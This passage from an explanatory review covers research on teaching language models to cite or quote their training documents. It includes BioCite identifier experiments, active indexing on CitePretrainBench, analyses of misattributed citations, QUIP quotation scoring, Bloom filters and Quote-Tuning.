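The second stage was instruction tuning, with three passes over about 186,000 example questions. Each example has a prompt $z$, a correct answer $r$ and the identifier $c$ of the document that contains the answer. The objective was

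$$\max_\theta \sum_{i=1}^{l} \left[ \log P(r^{(i)} \mid z^{(i)}; \theta) + \log P(c^{(i)} \mid r^{(i)}, z^{(i)}; \theta) \right],$$

where $l$ is the number of examples. The first term rewards the model for answering correctly. The second rewards it for naming the document, given the question and the answer.

The example questions used in instruction tuning came from only half of the documents. The model saw the other half in continual pretraining but was given no examples of answering questions about those documents or citing them. The main test used 20,000 questions about this held-out half. If the example questions had covered every document, the model could have memorised which identifier goes with which answer during instruction tuning, and a high score would not have shown that it learned the link from the documents themselves.

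Allen-Zhu and Li had already found that this distinction matters. In some of their tests, a model given practice questions about half of the people learned to answer nearly all of them, but could answer hardly any questions about the other half. Holding documents back is also realistic, since writing example questions for every document in a real pretraining corpus would cost too much.

Khalifa and colleagues also tried a variant in which the model recites part of the document before citing it. In continual pretraining, the identifier appears once, at the end of the document. In instruction tuning, the model learns to give its answer, continue with the rest of the document and then write the identifier. When asked what Tomas Kerr studied, for example, it would answer "Geology", add the sentence giving Kerr's date of birth and finish with "ker-whi".

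### Results on the held-out documents

Khalifa and colleagues computed Hits@1 only over questions the model answered correctly, meaning its answer exactly matched the expected one. They used constrained decoding, so the model could output only identifiers that exist in BioCite. A random guess would be right about once in 100,000 tries. Because each fact appears in only one document, every wrong citation names a real document that doesn't contain the fact.

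Khalifa and colleagues report exact figures for three of the versions. Multiplying the share of correct answers by Hits@1 gives the share of all questions for which the model got both the answer and the source right:

| Identifier | Correct answers | Hits@1 | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.9% | – | – |
| Surname letters, after every sentence | 88.8% | 47.3% | 42.0% |
| Eight random digits, after every sentence | 95.9% | 39.8% | 38.2% |

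The model answered most questions correctly in all three cases, but even with the better identifiers it cited the wrong document for more than half of those correct answers.

It's unclear why identifiers improved the answers. Khalifa and colleagues suggest that the identifiers tie the model's answers more closely to its training documents, but they did not test this. The surname letters can't be the reason, since random digits improved the answers even more.

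The model failed to cite the held-out documents when it was trained with a single identifier at the start or end. An identifier at the start does not train the model to predict the source from the text. It also made the model's answers much worse than the other placements did. Khalifa and colleagues suspect that the model came to rely on an identifier before each fact and did badly without one. This would fit the results of Gao and colleagues, whose model scored lower on benchmarks when it had seen source labels throughout training and was then tested without them.

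Putting the identifier at the end of a document trains the model to go from the whole text to its source. But the model can't get from an individual fact to the identifier, as Khalifa explains in *Training LLMs Cite Pretraining* (2025), a blog post looking back on the work. This is a problem for question answering, because a question and its answer contain a single fact.

Tay and colleagues trained a search model in much the same way, but theirs could find articles for new questions. One possible reason is that a Wikipedia article has a main subject, which usually appears in both its opening and the questions about it. A BioCite document is an arbitrary mix of facts about unrelated people, so a question about one person gives little information about the rest of the document.

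Repeating a document's identifier after every sentence solves this problem because the model must predict the identifier after reading only the first sentence, which is close to what it must do when answering a question.

Another solution is for the model to recite the document before giving its identifier. The identifier still appears only once in the training text, but the model now writes it after the same sentences that preceded it in pretraining. This requires the model to generate more text for every answer. The addition is small for documents of 57 tokens, but the ordinary web documents that Huang and colleagues collected for their later experiments average nearly 3,700 tokens, and a mistake in such a long recitation could lead the model to the wrong identifier.

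### Why shuffling helps and copying does not

All of these results depended on showing the model each document with its sentences shuffled into three random orders. Khalifa and colleagues call this document-level augmentation. They compared it with copying each fact into several different documents, which also exposes the model to the fact more often. Copying improved the model's answers but left Hits@1 unchanged, while shuffling improved Hits@1.

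Copying probably fails because every copy of the fact comes with a different identifier. Suppose Tomas Kerr's degree appears in three documents instead of one. The degree appears three times as often in training, so the model learns it better, but it appears with "ker-whi" no more often than before. The model also has three identifiers to associate with the same fact.

Work by Allen-Zhu and Li helps explain why shuffling does better. They trained small models from scratch on 100,000 invented biographies, then fine-tuned them on questions about half of the people and tested them on the other half. When each person had one biography and the facts always came in the same order, the model could reproduce the biographies almost perfectly but answered only 9.7% of the test questions. It did best on dates of birth (33%), which always came right after the name.

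They found that the model had learned to predict most facts from the facts before them. Roughly, it had learned that a person with a certain birthday and university works for a certain company, but it had not linked the company to the person's name. A question that gives only the name leaves out the earlier facts the model relies on.

If the same sentences appear in several orders, the text before a given fact changes, and only the person's name always comes before it. With one random order per person, the model answered 4.4% of the test questions correctly, and with five it answered 70%. Allen-Zhu and Li also trained simple classifiers to predict the first token of the employer's name from the model's internal activity just after the person's name. The classifiers were right 21% of the time with one order and 97% with five. When the five versions also used different wording, the model answered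 96.6% of the questions correctly.

The model must also recall the identifier, so the same problem could occur. If a document's sentences always come in the same order, the model can learn to predict the identifier from the sequence of facts instead of from each fact separately.

Shuffling may also help for a simpler reason, which Khalifa and colleagues do not discuss. When the identifier follows every sentence, the model can copy it from earlier in the document. In the example above, "ker-whi" already appears after the sentence about Siemens, so when the model reaches Tomas Kerr's degree, it can repeat that string without linking it to geology. Only the first sentence requires the model to recall the identifier from a fact.

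Shuffling gives more facts a turn in first place. In a document with $k$ sentences and $n$ random orders, the chance that a given fact comes first at least once is

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{k}\right)^n.$$

For four sentences, this is 25% with one order, 58% with three and 76% with five. For eight sentences and three orders, it is only 33%.

Copying could also explain why documents with more facts were harder for the model to cite. Khalifa and colleagues instead attribute this to the limited capacity of a short identifier, which has to be associated with more knowledge when the document is longer. Both explanations fit the results for repeated identifiers, but copying can't explain why longer documents were also harder in the recitation variant, where the identifier appears only once. The model may have done worse on them because it had more text to recite, and so more chances to make a mistake.

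Shuffling also triples the amount of training on each fact and its identifier, and Khalifa and colleagues do not report a test that repeats the documents without shuffling. Repetition alone is unlikely to explain the improvement, though. Allen-Zhu and Li trained models on each biography hundreds of times, and the models still couldn't answer questions about the biographies if the wording and order never changed.

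### Could the model have guessed from the surname?

The identifiers in BioCite contain part of the answer to the citation task. For a question about Tomas Kerr, the model could use the surname to produce an identifier with "ker" in it without having learned which document contains the fact.

Khalifa and colleagues tested for this by comparing questions about people with the same surname. For each question, they took the model's ten highest-ranked identifiers. They then measured how much the lists for each pair of questions overlapped, using the Jaccard index:

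$$J(A, B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}.$$

The Jaccard index is the number of identifiers that appear in both lists divided by the number that appear in at least one. If the model used only the surname, the two lists would be identical and the index would be 1. The average across 352,000 pairs was 0.08, so the lists in a typical pair overlapped little. For comparison, the index is 0.05 when two lists of ten share one identifier and 0.11 when they share two.

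This rules out a model that uses only the surname, but not one that uses the surname to narrow the choice. Examples from Khalifa and colleagues suggest that the model did narrow it this way. For questions about Adelyn West and Alissa West, the top three identifiers for each had zero overlap, but five of the six contained "wes".

Narrowing the choice to documents with the right surname can't by itself explain why the model was correct 47.3% of the time. BioCite uses 557 surnames, and a document mentions three people on average. If all surnames are about equally common, each one appears in roughly 540 documents, so a model that picked at random among those documents would be correct about 0.2% of the time.

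The random digits provide stronger evidence than the overlap test. They contain no names, so the model can't use the surname in the question to construct the identifier, but the model still reached 39.8%. Most of its success with surname letters therefore probably came from linking facts to documents.

The remaining difference of 7.5 percentage points may not be due to guessing either. Khalifa and colleagues think that digits are harder to associate with facts than pieces of words are. The model might also have learned which people appear in the same document. If it had learned that Kerr appears with Whitfield, it could build "ker-whi" or "whi-ker" from their names. It would still need to have learned something about the document, but would need to memorise less of the identifier.

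The format of identifiers can matter much more than it did in BioCite. Huang and colleagues trained a Llama model with 1 billion parameters on scientific papers, each followed by its identifier. They then gave the model a paper's text and had it rank the possible identifiers. It ranked the right one first for 53.3% of papers when the identifiers were titles, but for only 2.0% when they were numbers based on the papers' subjects. With identifiers made of keywords, the figure was between 27% and 32%. Titles had an advantage from the start, since the model ranked the right title first for 9.7% of papers even without this training.

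This test measures whether a model recognises a whole document, not whether it can cite the source of a fact. But a model that can't identify a paper from its full text is unlikely to cite it after answering a question about one detail.

### What repeated identifiers cost

Writing the identifier after every sentence increased the amount of training text by about 80%. The increase is so large partly because BioCite's sentences are short, averaging about 14 tokens, and each identifier with its markers must add about 11.

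Shuffling further increases the amount of text the model has to process. Using three versions of each document raises the total from 5.7 million tokens to 17.1 million, and repeating the identifiers brings it to about 31 million, more than five times the length of the original documents.

Training on repeated identifiers also made the model worse at predicting ordinary text. Khalifa and colleagues measured this with perplexity on Wikipedia articles. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability that a model gives to each token, so a higher value means worse prediction. Perplexity rose even when they trained on BioCite without identifiers, because the corpus doesn't resemble normal writing. It rose most when the identifier followed every sentence. A single identifier at the start also increased it a lot, while the recitation variant's perplexity was between those of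 the versions with no identifiers and with repeated ones. Khalifa and colleagues consider recitation the best compromise between citing accurately and preserving the model's general ability.

Repetition itself may not be what does the damage. Huang and colleagues later trained several copies of a model on a small set of fictional documents and measured the effect on Wikipedia text and on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions:

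| Further training | Perplexity on Wikipedia | TriviaQA accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.7 | 56.0% |
| Documents without identifiers | 32.2 | 50.8% |
| Title, once per document | 54.3 | 49.5% |
| Title, repeated | 39.8 | 51.2% |
| Number, once per document | 60.2 | 49.2% |

Repeated titles did less harm than single ones. Huang and colleagues think this differs from the earlier result because titles, unlike strings such as "ker-whi", are natural text. That's plausible, but they didn't test repeated numbers, which would have separated the effect of repetition from that of the format.

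The accuracy figures also suggest that higher perplexity doesn't necessarily mean lost knowledge. After fine-tuning on trivia questions, all the versions trained on the fictional documents scored within two percentage points of one another. Most of the drop from 56% came from training on a narrow set of documents, whether or not they had identifiers.

### The limits that Khalifa and colleagues acknowledge

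Khalifa and colleagues present their work as a proof of concept. They used invented data so that nothing else could affect the citations, and they tested only simple statements of fact, not common sense or other kinds of knowledge. BioCite states every fact in one of six sentence patterns and always uses the person's full name. Real documents paraphrase facts and spread them over several sentences, and Huang and colleagues found that repeated identifiers hardly help on such text.

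The experiments were also small. TinyLlama has 1.1 billion parameters, and even with shuffling and repeated identifiers, the corpus was tiny compared with the trillions of tokens in ordinary pretraining. Khalifa and colleagues say that hundreds of experiments at that scale would have required too much computing power.

They left answers that draw on several documents for future work. *DebugLM* (2026) tested a related case with models trained to tag each answer with its source. Each training example had one source, but the test questions required knowledge from two. The researchers generated ten outputs per question and counted a success if both correct tags appeared somewhere among them. By this measure, the models did better than a separate classifier that the researchers had trained to identify sources. But the measure doesn't penalise wrong tags, and a user who sees only one output might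 get only one of the two sources.

The last limit is that augmentation makes pretraining more expensive, and without it a model can't learn to cite documents it hasn't practised on. Khalifa and colleagues propose adding identifiers only to sources that developers consider reliable, such as Wikipedia. This would reduce the cost, but the model couldn't name any other source, even for facts it learned from one.

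## Does training for citation work on real documents?

Training for citation works to some extent on real documents, but it takes a lot of extra practice text. Huang and colleagues trained a model with 7 billion parameters on about 100,000 articles, papers and web pages, along with generated questions and answers about them. Between 24% and 33% of its citations were then correct, depending on the kind of question. When they only added titles to the documents, 2.4% of the model's citations were correct, both on scientific papers and on fictional documents.

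### The documents and the questions

Huang and colleagues wanted something closer to a real pretraining corpus than BioCite, the invented biographies that Khalifa and colleagues used. They assembled a benchmark called CitePretrainBench, which Huang and colleagues presented in 2026 at ICLR, a machine learning conference. Its corpus has five parts:

| Source | Documents | Tokens (millions) | Question set |
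|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 30,025 | 110.6 | ASQA |
| arXiv papers | 22,743 | 114.0 | SciQAG |
| Common Crawl web pages | 32,124 | 155.9 | ELI5 |
| RepliQA | 7,182 | 8.9 | RepliQA |
| Generated web pages | 7,593 | 2.2 | None |

The RepliQA documents are fictional and came out after most models' training had ended, so a model can't already know what they contain. When no web page supported a claim in a training answer, GPT-4o generated a page that did.

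This corpus has about as many documents as BioCite but nearly 70 times as much text. It is still tiny by pretraining standards. The final mix for Olmo 3 has roughly 39,000 times as many documents, most of them irrelevant to any particular set of test questions. To limit the computing required, Huang and colleagues mainly included documents needed to answer their test questions.

Each document's identifier is its title. Many web pages and RepliQA documents shared a title with another document, so a language model renamed them until every title was unique. These new titles may describe their documents better than the originals did.

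Each question set has its own test for whether an answer is correct:

| Question set | Questions | Score for the answer |
|---|---|---|
| ASQA | Ambiguous factual questions that need several Wikipedia articles | Share of the reference answers that appear word for word |
| ELI5 | Open questions from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five" | Share of three reference claims that the answer supports |
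| SciQAG | Questions about one scientific paper | Accuracy rating by GPT-4.1 |
| RepliQA | Questions about one fictional document | Verdict by GPT-4.1 |

Citations are also judged by two standards. Answers to ASQA and ELI5 questions are long, so GPT-4.1 splits them into single claims. For each claim, another model checks whether any passage of the cited document entails it. On SciQAG and RepliQA, a citation is correct only if it names the document the question was written from.

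The scores include citations attached to wrong answers, so they aren't directly comparable with the 47.3% on BioCite, which covers only correct answers.

### One article and three kinds of training text

Consider the Wikipedia article on the American film director Jack Arnold, which has the title *Jack Arnold (director)*.

In passive indexing, a program cuts the article into chunks of 768 tokens and puts the title after each chunk. This trains the model to produce the title after several hundred words about Arnold, but users won't ask questions in that form.

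Active indexing adds generated questions and answers in two directions. Forward augmentation goes from the identifier to the facts. A language model extracts up to ten important names, dates or concepts from the article and writes questions about how each one relates to it. For example, one question asks how the television western *Alias Smith and Jones* is connected to Arnold's career according to the document *Jack Arnold (director)*, and the answer explains that Arnold directed several episodes. The training example doesn't include the article, so the model being trained has to learn to recall its content from the title.

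Backward augmentation goes from facts to identifiers. A program takes a passage from the article, searches the corpus for related passages in one to three other documents, and has a language model write a question that requires combining them. The answer names a source for each claim. For Arnold, the question might ask how directors of 1950s science fiction films moved into television, and the claims about Arnold would end with *Jack Arnold (director)*. One real example combines three materials science papers to explain how molecular weight and chemical treatment affect polypropylene composites.

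The original corpus contained 0.39 billion tokens. Forward augmentation added 1.28 billion tokens and backward augmentation added 1.47 billion, which together is about seven times the size of the original corpus.

After this continual pretraining, every version of the model was instruction-tuned on at most 5,000 questions with cited answers. In the tests, constrained decoding limited the model's citations to titles in the corpus.

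In the BioCite experiments, Khalifa and colleagues tested their model on documents for which it had seen no practice questions. Huang and colleagues kept the SciQAG and RepliQA test documents out of the instruction tuning, but active indexing generates practice questions for every document, including these. That's a fair test of the method, since a developer could do the same for any document. But the results don't show whether a model would learn to cite documents it had read but never practised on.

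The generated text also contains mistakes. In the example that Huang and colleagues print, one answer dates *Alias Smith and Jones* to the 1950s, but the show ran from 1971 to 1973. Two of the four answers begin with a statement that the article doesn't give the requested detail. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that such errors may subtly harm the model.

The quality of the practice text matters. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters was trained on RepliQA, using backward augmentation from either GPT-4.1-mini or a small Qwen model that was cheaper to run. Citation precision was 30.6% with the GPT-4.1-mini text and 25.3% with the Qwen text, even though there was more Qwen text. Both were far above the 2.6% for passive indexing.

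### How accurate the citations were

The main experiments used Qwen-2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. This table gives its citation precision in per cent:

| Training before instruction tuning | ASQA | ELI5 | SciQAG | RepliQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.0 | 5.9 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Passive indexing | 24.1 | 8.9 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| Title after every fact | 20.5 | 11.2 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Forward augmentation | 26.7 | 18.6 | 23.6 | 12.6 |
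| Backward augmentation | 31.4 | 28.0 | 30.8 | 21.6 |
| Both (active indexing) | 30.9 | 29.3 | 32.6 | 24.4 |

Repeating the identifier after every fact, which had worked on BioCite, hardly helped. Huang and colleagues attribute this to BioCite's rigid structure, where a question closely matches the sentence that answers it. However, they don't mention shuffling sentences when they describe this baseline, and all the BioCite results depended on shuffling. The older method might therefore have done better with shuffling, although web pages with their sentences in random order would be odd training text.

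Backward augmentation accounts for most of the improvement, as expected, because it trains the model on the task being tested. On ASQA it did slightly better alone than in combination, but the difference was only half a percentage point, which is too small to mean much on 863 questions.

It is more surprising that forward augmentation helped so much by itself. When Tay and colleagues trained a model only to produce text from an identifier, it couldn't find any articles for new questions. The wording of the generated questions may explain the difference. In the four printed questions about Arnold, the title comes near the end, after the series name and what the question asks about the series. Next-token training on these questions would also give the model some practice at predicting a title from a topic. Huang and colleagues did not test this explanation.

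Answers also scored higher with active indexing than with passive indexing, at 31.9% versus 24.8% on RepliQA and 27.6% versus 21.5% on ASQA. On SciQAG, however, answer scores barely changed, from 65.9% before the model trained on the papers to 66.6% after active indexing, while citation precision rose from 0.6% to 32.6%. Apparently, either the model learned which paper to cite for answers it could already give, or GPT-4.1 rated the answers too leniently to show what the model had learned from the papers. Either possibility complicates Huang and colleagues' claim that these citations show where an answer came from.

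### Larger models and a comparison with GPT-4.1

Huang and colleagues repeated the experiment with four other models. Citation precision after active indexing was:

| Model | ASQA | ELI5 | SciQAG | RepliQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 3 billion parameters | 23.9 | 19.7 | 20.0 | 10.5 |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 30.9 | 29.3 | 32.6 | 24.4 |
| Qwen, 14 billion | 40.9 | 33.2 | 34.8 | 30.8 |
| Llama, 3 billion | 29.0 | 25.9 | 13.2 | 13.9 |
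| Llama, 8 billion | 31.7 | 30.7 | 39.3 | 36.2 |

Within each family, larger models cited more accurately on every question set. But with passive indexing, even the Qwen model with 14 billion parameters got only 2.3% of its citations right on SciQAG and 2.0% on RepliQA.

Some of the improvement comes from larger models adding fewer wrong citations. The small Llama model named the right paper for 32.8% of the SciQAG questions, nearly as often as Qwen-7B (33.6%). Its precision was only 13.2% because it also named wrong papers. If we looked only at precision, we would conclude that it remembered far fewer of the sources.

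Nobody knows whether this trend continues in much larger models. Huang and colleagues say that active indexing might keep improving, level off or get worse at 100 billion parameters.

GPT-4.1 was also given three worked examples and asked to answer with citations. Its answers were much better than Qwen's, scoring 93.0% on SciQAG, but its citation precision was 23.0% on ASQA and 0.0% on ELI5 and SciQAG. It was not tested on RepliQA.

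The comparison favors Qwen, which could only output titles from the corpus. GPT-4.1 could write anything, because outside researchers can't constrain its output in the same way. Some of the web pages also had titles that a language model had invented for the benchmark, which GPT-4.1 could not have learned. On SciQAG, it got no credit for citing a different paper that supports the same answer. The zeros show that a capable model won't reproduce this benchmark's identifiers without training, but not that it can't cite its training data.

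A test in economics and finance gave a less bleak result. *EconCausal* (2025) asked 19 models, without search, to identify each of 68 papers from the setting, cause and outcome it studied. A model had to give the right title and journal and at least one author. Commercial models identified 22.7% of the papers on average, and open models 0.6%. None of the models had gone through active indexing. The sample is small, and all the papers come from a well-known working paper series, so the rate for ordinary papers is probably lower.

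### Why memorising a title is not enough

Passive indexing does teach a model titles. The difficulty is getting it to use them. Huang and colleagues showed this with versions of Qwen-7B that they trained only on RepliQA. They gave each version four kinds of prompt and checked how often it ranked the right title first:

| The model is given | Passive indexing | Passive, more repetitions | Active indexing |
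|---|---|---|---|
| The full document | 27.0% | 74.6% | 95.2% |
| Part of the document | 5.8% | 10.6% | 72.8% |
| A question and the reference answer | 8.6% | 6.6% | 66.4% |
| A question and the model's own answer | 7.8% | 6.0% | 54.2% |

Training the model more times on the same documents and titles made it nearly three times as good at recognising a full document, but no better at naming the source of its own answers, which is what a user would want. The active version did well on both tasks.

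Huang and colleagues conclude that repetition hurts citation through overfitting, meaning that the model learns the training text too literally. The evidence for harm is weak, and it is safer to conclude only that repetition doesn't help. All the percentages are multiples of 0.2, which suggests a test of about 500 questions, so the drop from 7.8% to 6.0% would be nine questions. The share of cases with the right title among the top ten also rose slightly, from 19.6% to 22.4%.

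The last two rows also show how much the model's own mistakes affect its citations. The active version named the right source 66.4% of the time when given the reference answer, but 54.2% of the time when using its own answer, which could be wrong.

Jang, Kim and Lee found the same kind of gap with simple facts. In *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (2026), they taught a small model the capitals of invented countries, always in sentences such as "The capital of X is Y". The model could complete these sentences for nearly every country, but it never gave the right capital when the prompt was a list entry, "- Capital of X:". Training it four times as long made no difference.

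A second model learned the same capitals from the same sentences, but it had earlier been trained on facts about other countries in five formats, including questions and commands. It completed 97.7% of the list entries, though its training had not included the list format either.

The first model had stored the capitals but failed to retrieve them. Jang and colleagues showed this by adding a fixed direction to the model's internal activity just before it answered. The direction contained no information about any particular capital, but adding it raised the share of correct list entries from 0% to 92.1%.

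Passive indexing may fail for a similar reason. The model learns to produce a title at the end of a long passage, but a short question with a short answer is a very different prompt. This is only an analogy, since Jang and colleagues did not study citations. In their experiments, practice with currencies was nearly as useful for retrieving capitals as practice with other capitals. If citing works the same way, a model could first practise citing some documents and then learn the rest passively, which would take less compute. Huang and colleagues taught the citation format after the model had learned the documents, so their results don't rule this out.

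### More practice text

On RepliQA, Huang and colleagues compared three ways of increasing the training text to 16 times the original amount. Repeating the same text more often brought no benefit. Paraphrasing the facts and appending titles to the paraphrases worked less well than active indexing, which was still improving at the largest amount they tried. Active indexing therefore benefits from its questions and answers that use the titles, as well as from varied wording.

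A model that learned only RepliQA reached a citation precision of 46.7%, compared with 24.4% in the main experiment, where RepliQA made up 7% of the documents. The smaller corpus had fewer documents to tell apart, and the researchers could generate more practice text for each one. They did not separate these two effects, which matters because a developer can generate more practice text but can't make a pretraining corpus small.

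### Is the model guessing from the titles?

Models learn titles much better than numerical codes. But a title reveals what a document is about, so a model could pick a plausible title without remembering the document.

Models clearly have an advantage when citing Wikipedia. Before training on the corpus, Qwen-7B had a citation precision of 20.0% on ASQA, which is based on Wikipedia, compared with less than 1% on SciQAG and RepliQA. Its original pretraining data probably included Wikipedia, and Wikipedia's titles are unusually easy to guess. In a preliminary test on trivia questions, a Llama model with 1 billion parameters answered 34.7% correctly but got 59.6% of its citations right, so it often named the right article without giving the right answer.

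Huang and colleagues tested for guessing on RepliQA. They took each question with its answer and ranked 6,822 titles by how similar they were in meaning. In over 90% of cases, at least one wrong title was more similar than the right one, so a model that always chose the most similar title would be right less than 10% of the time. They then divided the questions into four groups according to the rank of the right title:

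| Group | Average rank of the right title | Citation precision |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 2 | 55.9% |
| Medium | 10 | 49.6% |
| Hard | 60 | 40.1% |
| Very hard | 761 | 40.0% |

The model's precision of 40.0% in the last group is good evidence that it had learned which document contains which fact. If it relied on similarity alone, it would almost never be right there, because hundreds of wrong titles look more suitable. Titles still help, by up to 16 percentage points.

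The test is limited because a separate program measured the similarity, and Qwen may notice connections between a question and a title that the program misses. The result also applies only to RepliQA, and nobody has run the same test on the arXiv papers or the web pages.

### What the wrong citations look like

Because of constrained decoding, all the errors are misattributed references. Huang and colleagues describe several kinds but don't say how common each is.

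One kind of wrong citation is called a "title lure", in which the document's title fits the topic but its text doesn't support the answer. When asked how Boston is dealing with unequal access to communications technology, the model answered that the city provides subsidised smartphones and free workshops, and cited *Integrative Technologies in Smart City Infrastructure*. The right source was *Boston's Infrastructure Development Initiatives*. A reader who judged the citation by its title would have no reason to doubt it.

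In a similar case, the model gave the right date for the last game of Copenhagen's basketball season but cited the Wikipedia article on Copenhagen. The date came from a fictional RepliQA document about amateur sports in the city.

Other errors are easy to spot. When asked why online communities decline as they grow, the model gave a good answer but cited a document about the far right in Canada for three of its claims. When asked why so many drugs cause a dry mouth, it made several claims that its sources supported, but none of those claims explained the cause.

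The strict scoring on RepliQA counts some good citations as wrong. Huang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 check their best Qwen-7B model trained on RepliQA, and in 7% of cases, the cited document supported the answer but wasn't the designated one. In another 6.2%, the citation was right but the answer was wrong. The score counts these as successes, although a user would get a false answer with a source that doesn't support it and may contradict it.

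### Effects on the rest of the model

Active indexing harmed the model's predictions of other text less than any training method in the earlier perplexity comparison. After training on RepliQA, the actively indexed model had a perplexity of 26.5 on Wikipedia, compared with 32.2 for the model trained on the documents without titles. On arXiv papers, perplexity was 4.6 before training, 6.7 after training on the documents alone and 5.4 after active indexing.

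The generated questions and answers probably help because they are ordinary prose on many subjects, and because the fictional documents make up a smaller share of the training data. All the versions trained on the same number of tokens, so active indexing didn't benefit from a shorter run. Active indexing also made little difference to general knowledge, since the active version got 50.5% of the trivia questions right, about the same as the others.

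These figures all come from models trained only on RepliQA. A more varied corpus should do less harm, but Huang and colleagues did not report the same measurements for the models in their main experiment.

### Later experiments

No independent replication of active indexing seems to have appeared by December 2026. *Train, Retrieve, or Both?* (Asaria, Salomone and Gandhi, 2026) comes closest, but it changes too much to confirm or refute the original result. It trained Qwen2.5-7B on 1,473 generated questions about Ontario's tenancy law, each with the provision that answers it, and then asked the model to cite the law from memory.

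Before training, 81% of the model's citations were to provisions that don't exist, and the model scored zero. Training reduced that share to about 15% but raised the score only to 0.148 out of 1. Citing the right section but the wrong subsection earned half marks. The same model scored 0.44 without training when it could look up the law. The test had only 27 questions, so 0.148 is equivalent to four fully correct answers.

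The poor result is weak evidence against active indexing. Asaria and colleagues trained the model only to go from a question to a provision, and they trained a small number of added weights while keeping the original ones fixed. They also didn't restrict its output to real provisions when it cited from memory. Most importantly, the identifiers were section numbers, which don't describe the content, and Huang and colleagues had already found that models learn numerical codes badly.

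*DebugLM* avoids the problem of learning thousands of identifiers by labelling whole datasets. Two 8-billion-parameter models learned to tag each answer with one of five datasets, and they chose the right tag about 96% of the time. But the datasets were easy to tell apart, since one contained medical questions and another was about fictional authors. A separate 1-billion-parameter classifier, given only the text, chose correctly about 98% of the time. The test questions were also new to the models, so a correct tag identified the kind of data, not a particular training example.

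In a harder test, the models had to choose among 199 tags, one for each fictional author, which are closer to document identifiers. They did better than search and text-matching methods. *DebugLM* argues that labelling every training example would require too much computing power, but experiments by Huang and colleagues show that this isn't true for a corpus of 100,000 documents. *DebugLM* leaves open whether tags would still work with millions of overlapping sources.

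## Can a model quote its training data instead of naming it?

To some extent, a model can answer in the exact words of a trusted text such as Wikipedia, and software can check those words against the text. Asking for quotes in the prompt helps a little, and training helps much more. One method raised the share of a model's wording that appears in Wikipedia from 35% to 55%. A match shows that the words occur somewhere in the corpus, but not that the answer is true or which document the model learned it from.

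A model that quotes its training data instead of naming it doesn't have to link each fact to an identifier, which is the hardest part of learning to cite. Khalifa and colleagues also had a model recite its training text, but only as a step towards producing the identifier.

### Asking for Wikipedia's words

The simplest method is to add a sentence to the prompt. In *According to* (2023), Weller, Marone and colleagues tried eight wordings with ChatGPT, including "Answer according to Wikipedia." The most effective was "Respond to this question using only information that can be attributed to Wikipedia."

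To measure the effect, they introduced the QUIP score (short for Quoted Information Precision). A program takes every string of 25 consecutive characters in an answer $Y$, which is about five words, and checks whether it occurs in a corpus $C$:

$$\text{QUIP}(Y; C) = \frac{\text{25-character strings in } Y \text{ that occur in } C}{\text{all 25-character strings in } Y}.$$

An answer of 84 characters contains 60 strings of 25 characters, one starting at each of the first 60 characters. Suppose the first 54 characters match a Wikipedia article exactly and nothing else matches. Then 30 of the 60 strings lie entirely within the matching part, so the score is 50%. If the 54 characters were instead split into two separate pieces of 27, each piece would contain only three strings, and the score would be 6/60, or 10%.

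Unrelated texts share stock phrases, so a realistic baseline is above zero. Random documents from the Pile, a large public training corpus, scored 17% against Wikipedia, while Wikipedia's own articles scored 99.9%.

On Natural Questions, a set of questions people typed into Google, the best wording raised ChatGPT's score from 32.8% to 37.0%. Asking for information from Reddit lowered it to 26.5%, so the model was responding to the named source and not just to a longer prompt. Accuracy hardly changed, rising from 32.9% to 33.9% on Natural Questions and falling from 77.8% to 76.6% on trivia questions.

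Weller and colleagues report relative gains of 5% to 105% in overlap with Wikipedia across several models. FLAN-T5 XXL gained the most, with its overlap rising from 14.9% to 30.6% on the Reddit questions of ELI5. Without the instruction, its answers had matched Wikipedia less than a random document does. GPT-4 rose from 21.0% to 24.7% on the same questions, and the smallest models gained nothing. The method also worked with other sources. When ChatGPT was told to base its answers about tax cases on the US tax code, their overlap with the code rose from 4.4% to 13.3%.

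Answers with more quotation also contained fewer hallucinations. In a manual check of 200 answers, the hallucination rate was about 21% for answers with quotation scores below 50% and 6% for those with scores above 75%. Quoting may not be the reason, though. The models quoted more when the question was about something well known, and they probably make fewer mistakes about such subjects anyway.

### A fast way to check the words

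Weller and colleagues estimated that an ordinary lookup table of all the strings in Wikipedia would take about 1.5 terabytes of memory. They instead used a Bloom filter, a compact data structure from 1970 that Marone and Van Durme (2023) had adapted to training corpora in *Data Portraits*.

A Bloom filter is a long row of bits that all start at 0. To add a string, a program runs it through several hash functions, each of which gives a position in the row, and sets the bits at those positions to 1. To test a string, the program computes its positions the same way. If any of those bits is 0, the string was never added. If all are 1, the string is probably in the corpus, but other strings may have set the same bits. The filter can therefore produce false positives but no false negatives.

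With $m$ bits, $n$ stored strings and $k$ hash functions, the false positive rate is about

$$\left(1 - e^{-kn/m}\right)^k.$$

With 14 bits per string and ten hash functions, the error rate is about 0.1%. Marone and Van Durme aimed for this rate and measured 0.07% on newspaper articles too recent to be in the corpus. Their filter for the Pile is 27 gigabytes, 3% of the size of the corpus. Cutting the error rate to a tenth would increase the filter to about 36 gigabytes.

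To save space, that filter stores only every 50th string of 50 characters, so the stored strings don't overlap. It can therefore miss a passage shorter than 99 characters, which may not contain a complete stored string.

An error rate of 0.1% hardly affects a QUIP score. The bigger drawback is that the filter doesn't record locations, so it can show that a phrase is in Wikipedia but not which article it comes from. But this also means a company could publish a filter for its private training data without publishing the text.

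### Training a model to quote

Zhang, Marone and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable by Design*, used the QUIP score to train models. Their method, Quote-Tuning, needs no human raters:

1. The model writes 32 answers to each of 20,000 questions from Natural Questions.
2. A program computes each answer's QUIP score against Wikipedia.
3. For each question, the program picks a preferred and a rejected answer. The preferred one must score more than 10 percentage points higher, and their lengths must differ by less than 10%. If several pairs qualify, the program takes the one with the highest average score, and if none does, it drops the question.
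4. The model trains on these pairs.

Suppose the model had written only four answers:

| Answer | QUIP score | Length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| A | 52% | 118 |
| B | 47% | 112 |
| C | 35% | 115 |
| D | 20% | 60 |

A and B are too close in score to pair with each other, and D is too short to pair with any other answer. That leaves two pairs, A with C and B with C. The first pair has the higher average, so the model learns to prefer A to C.

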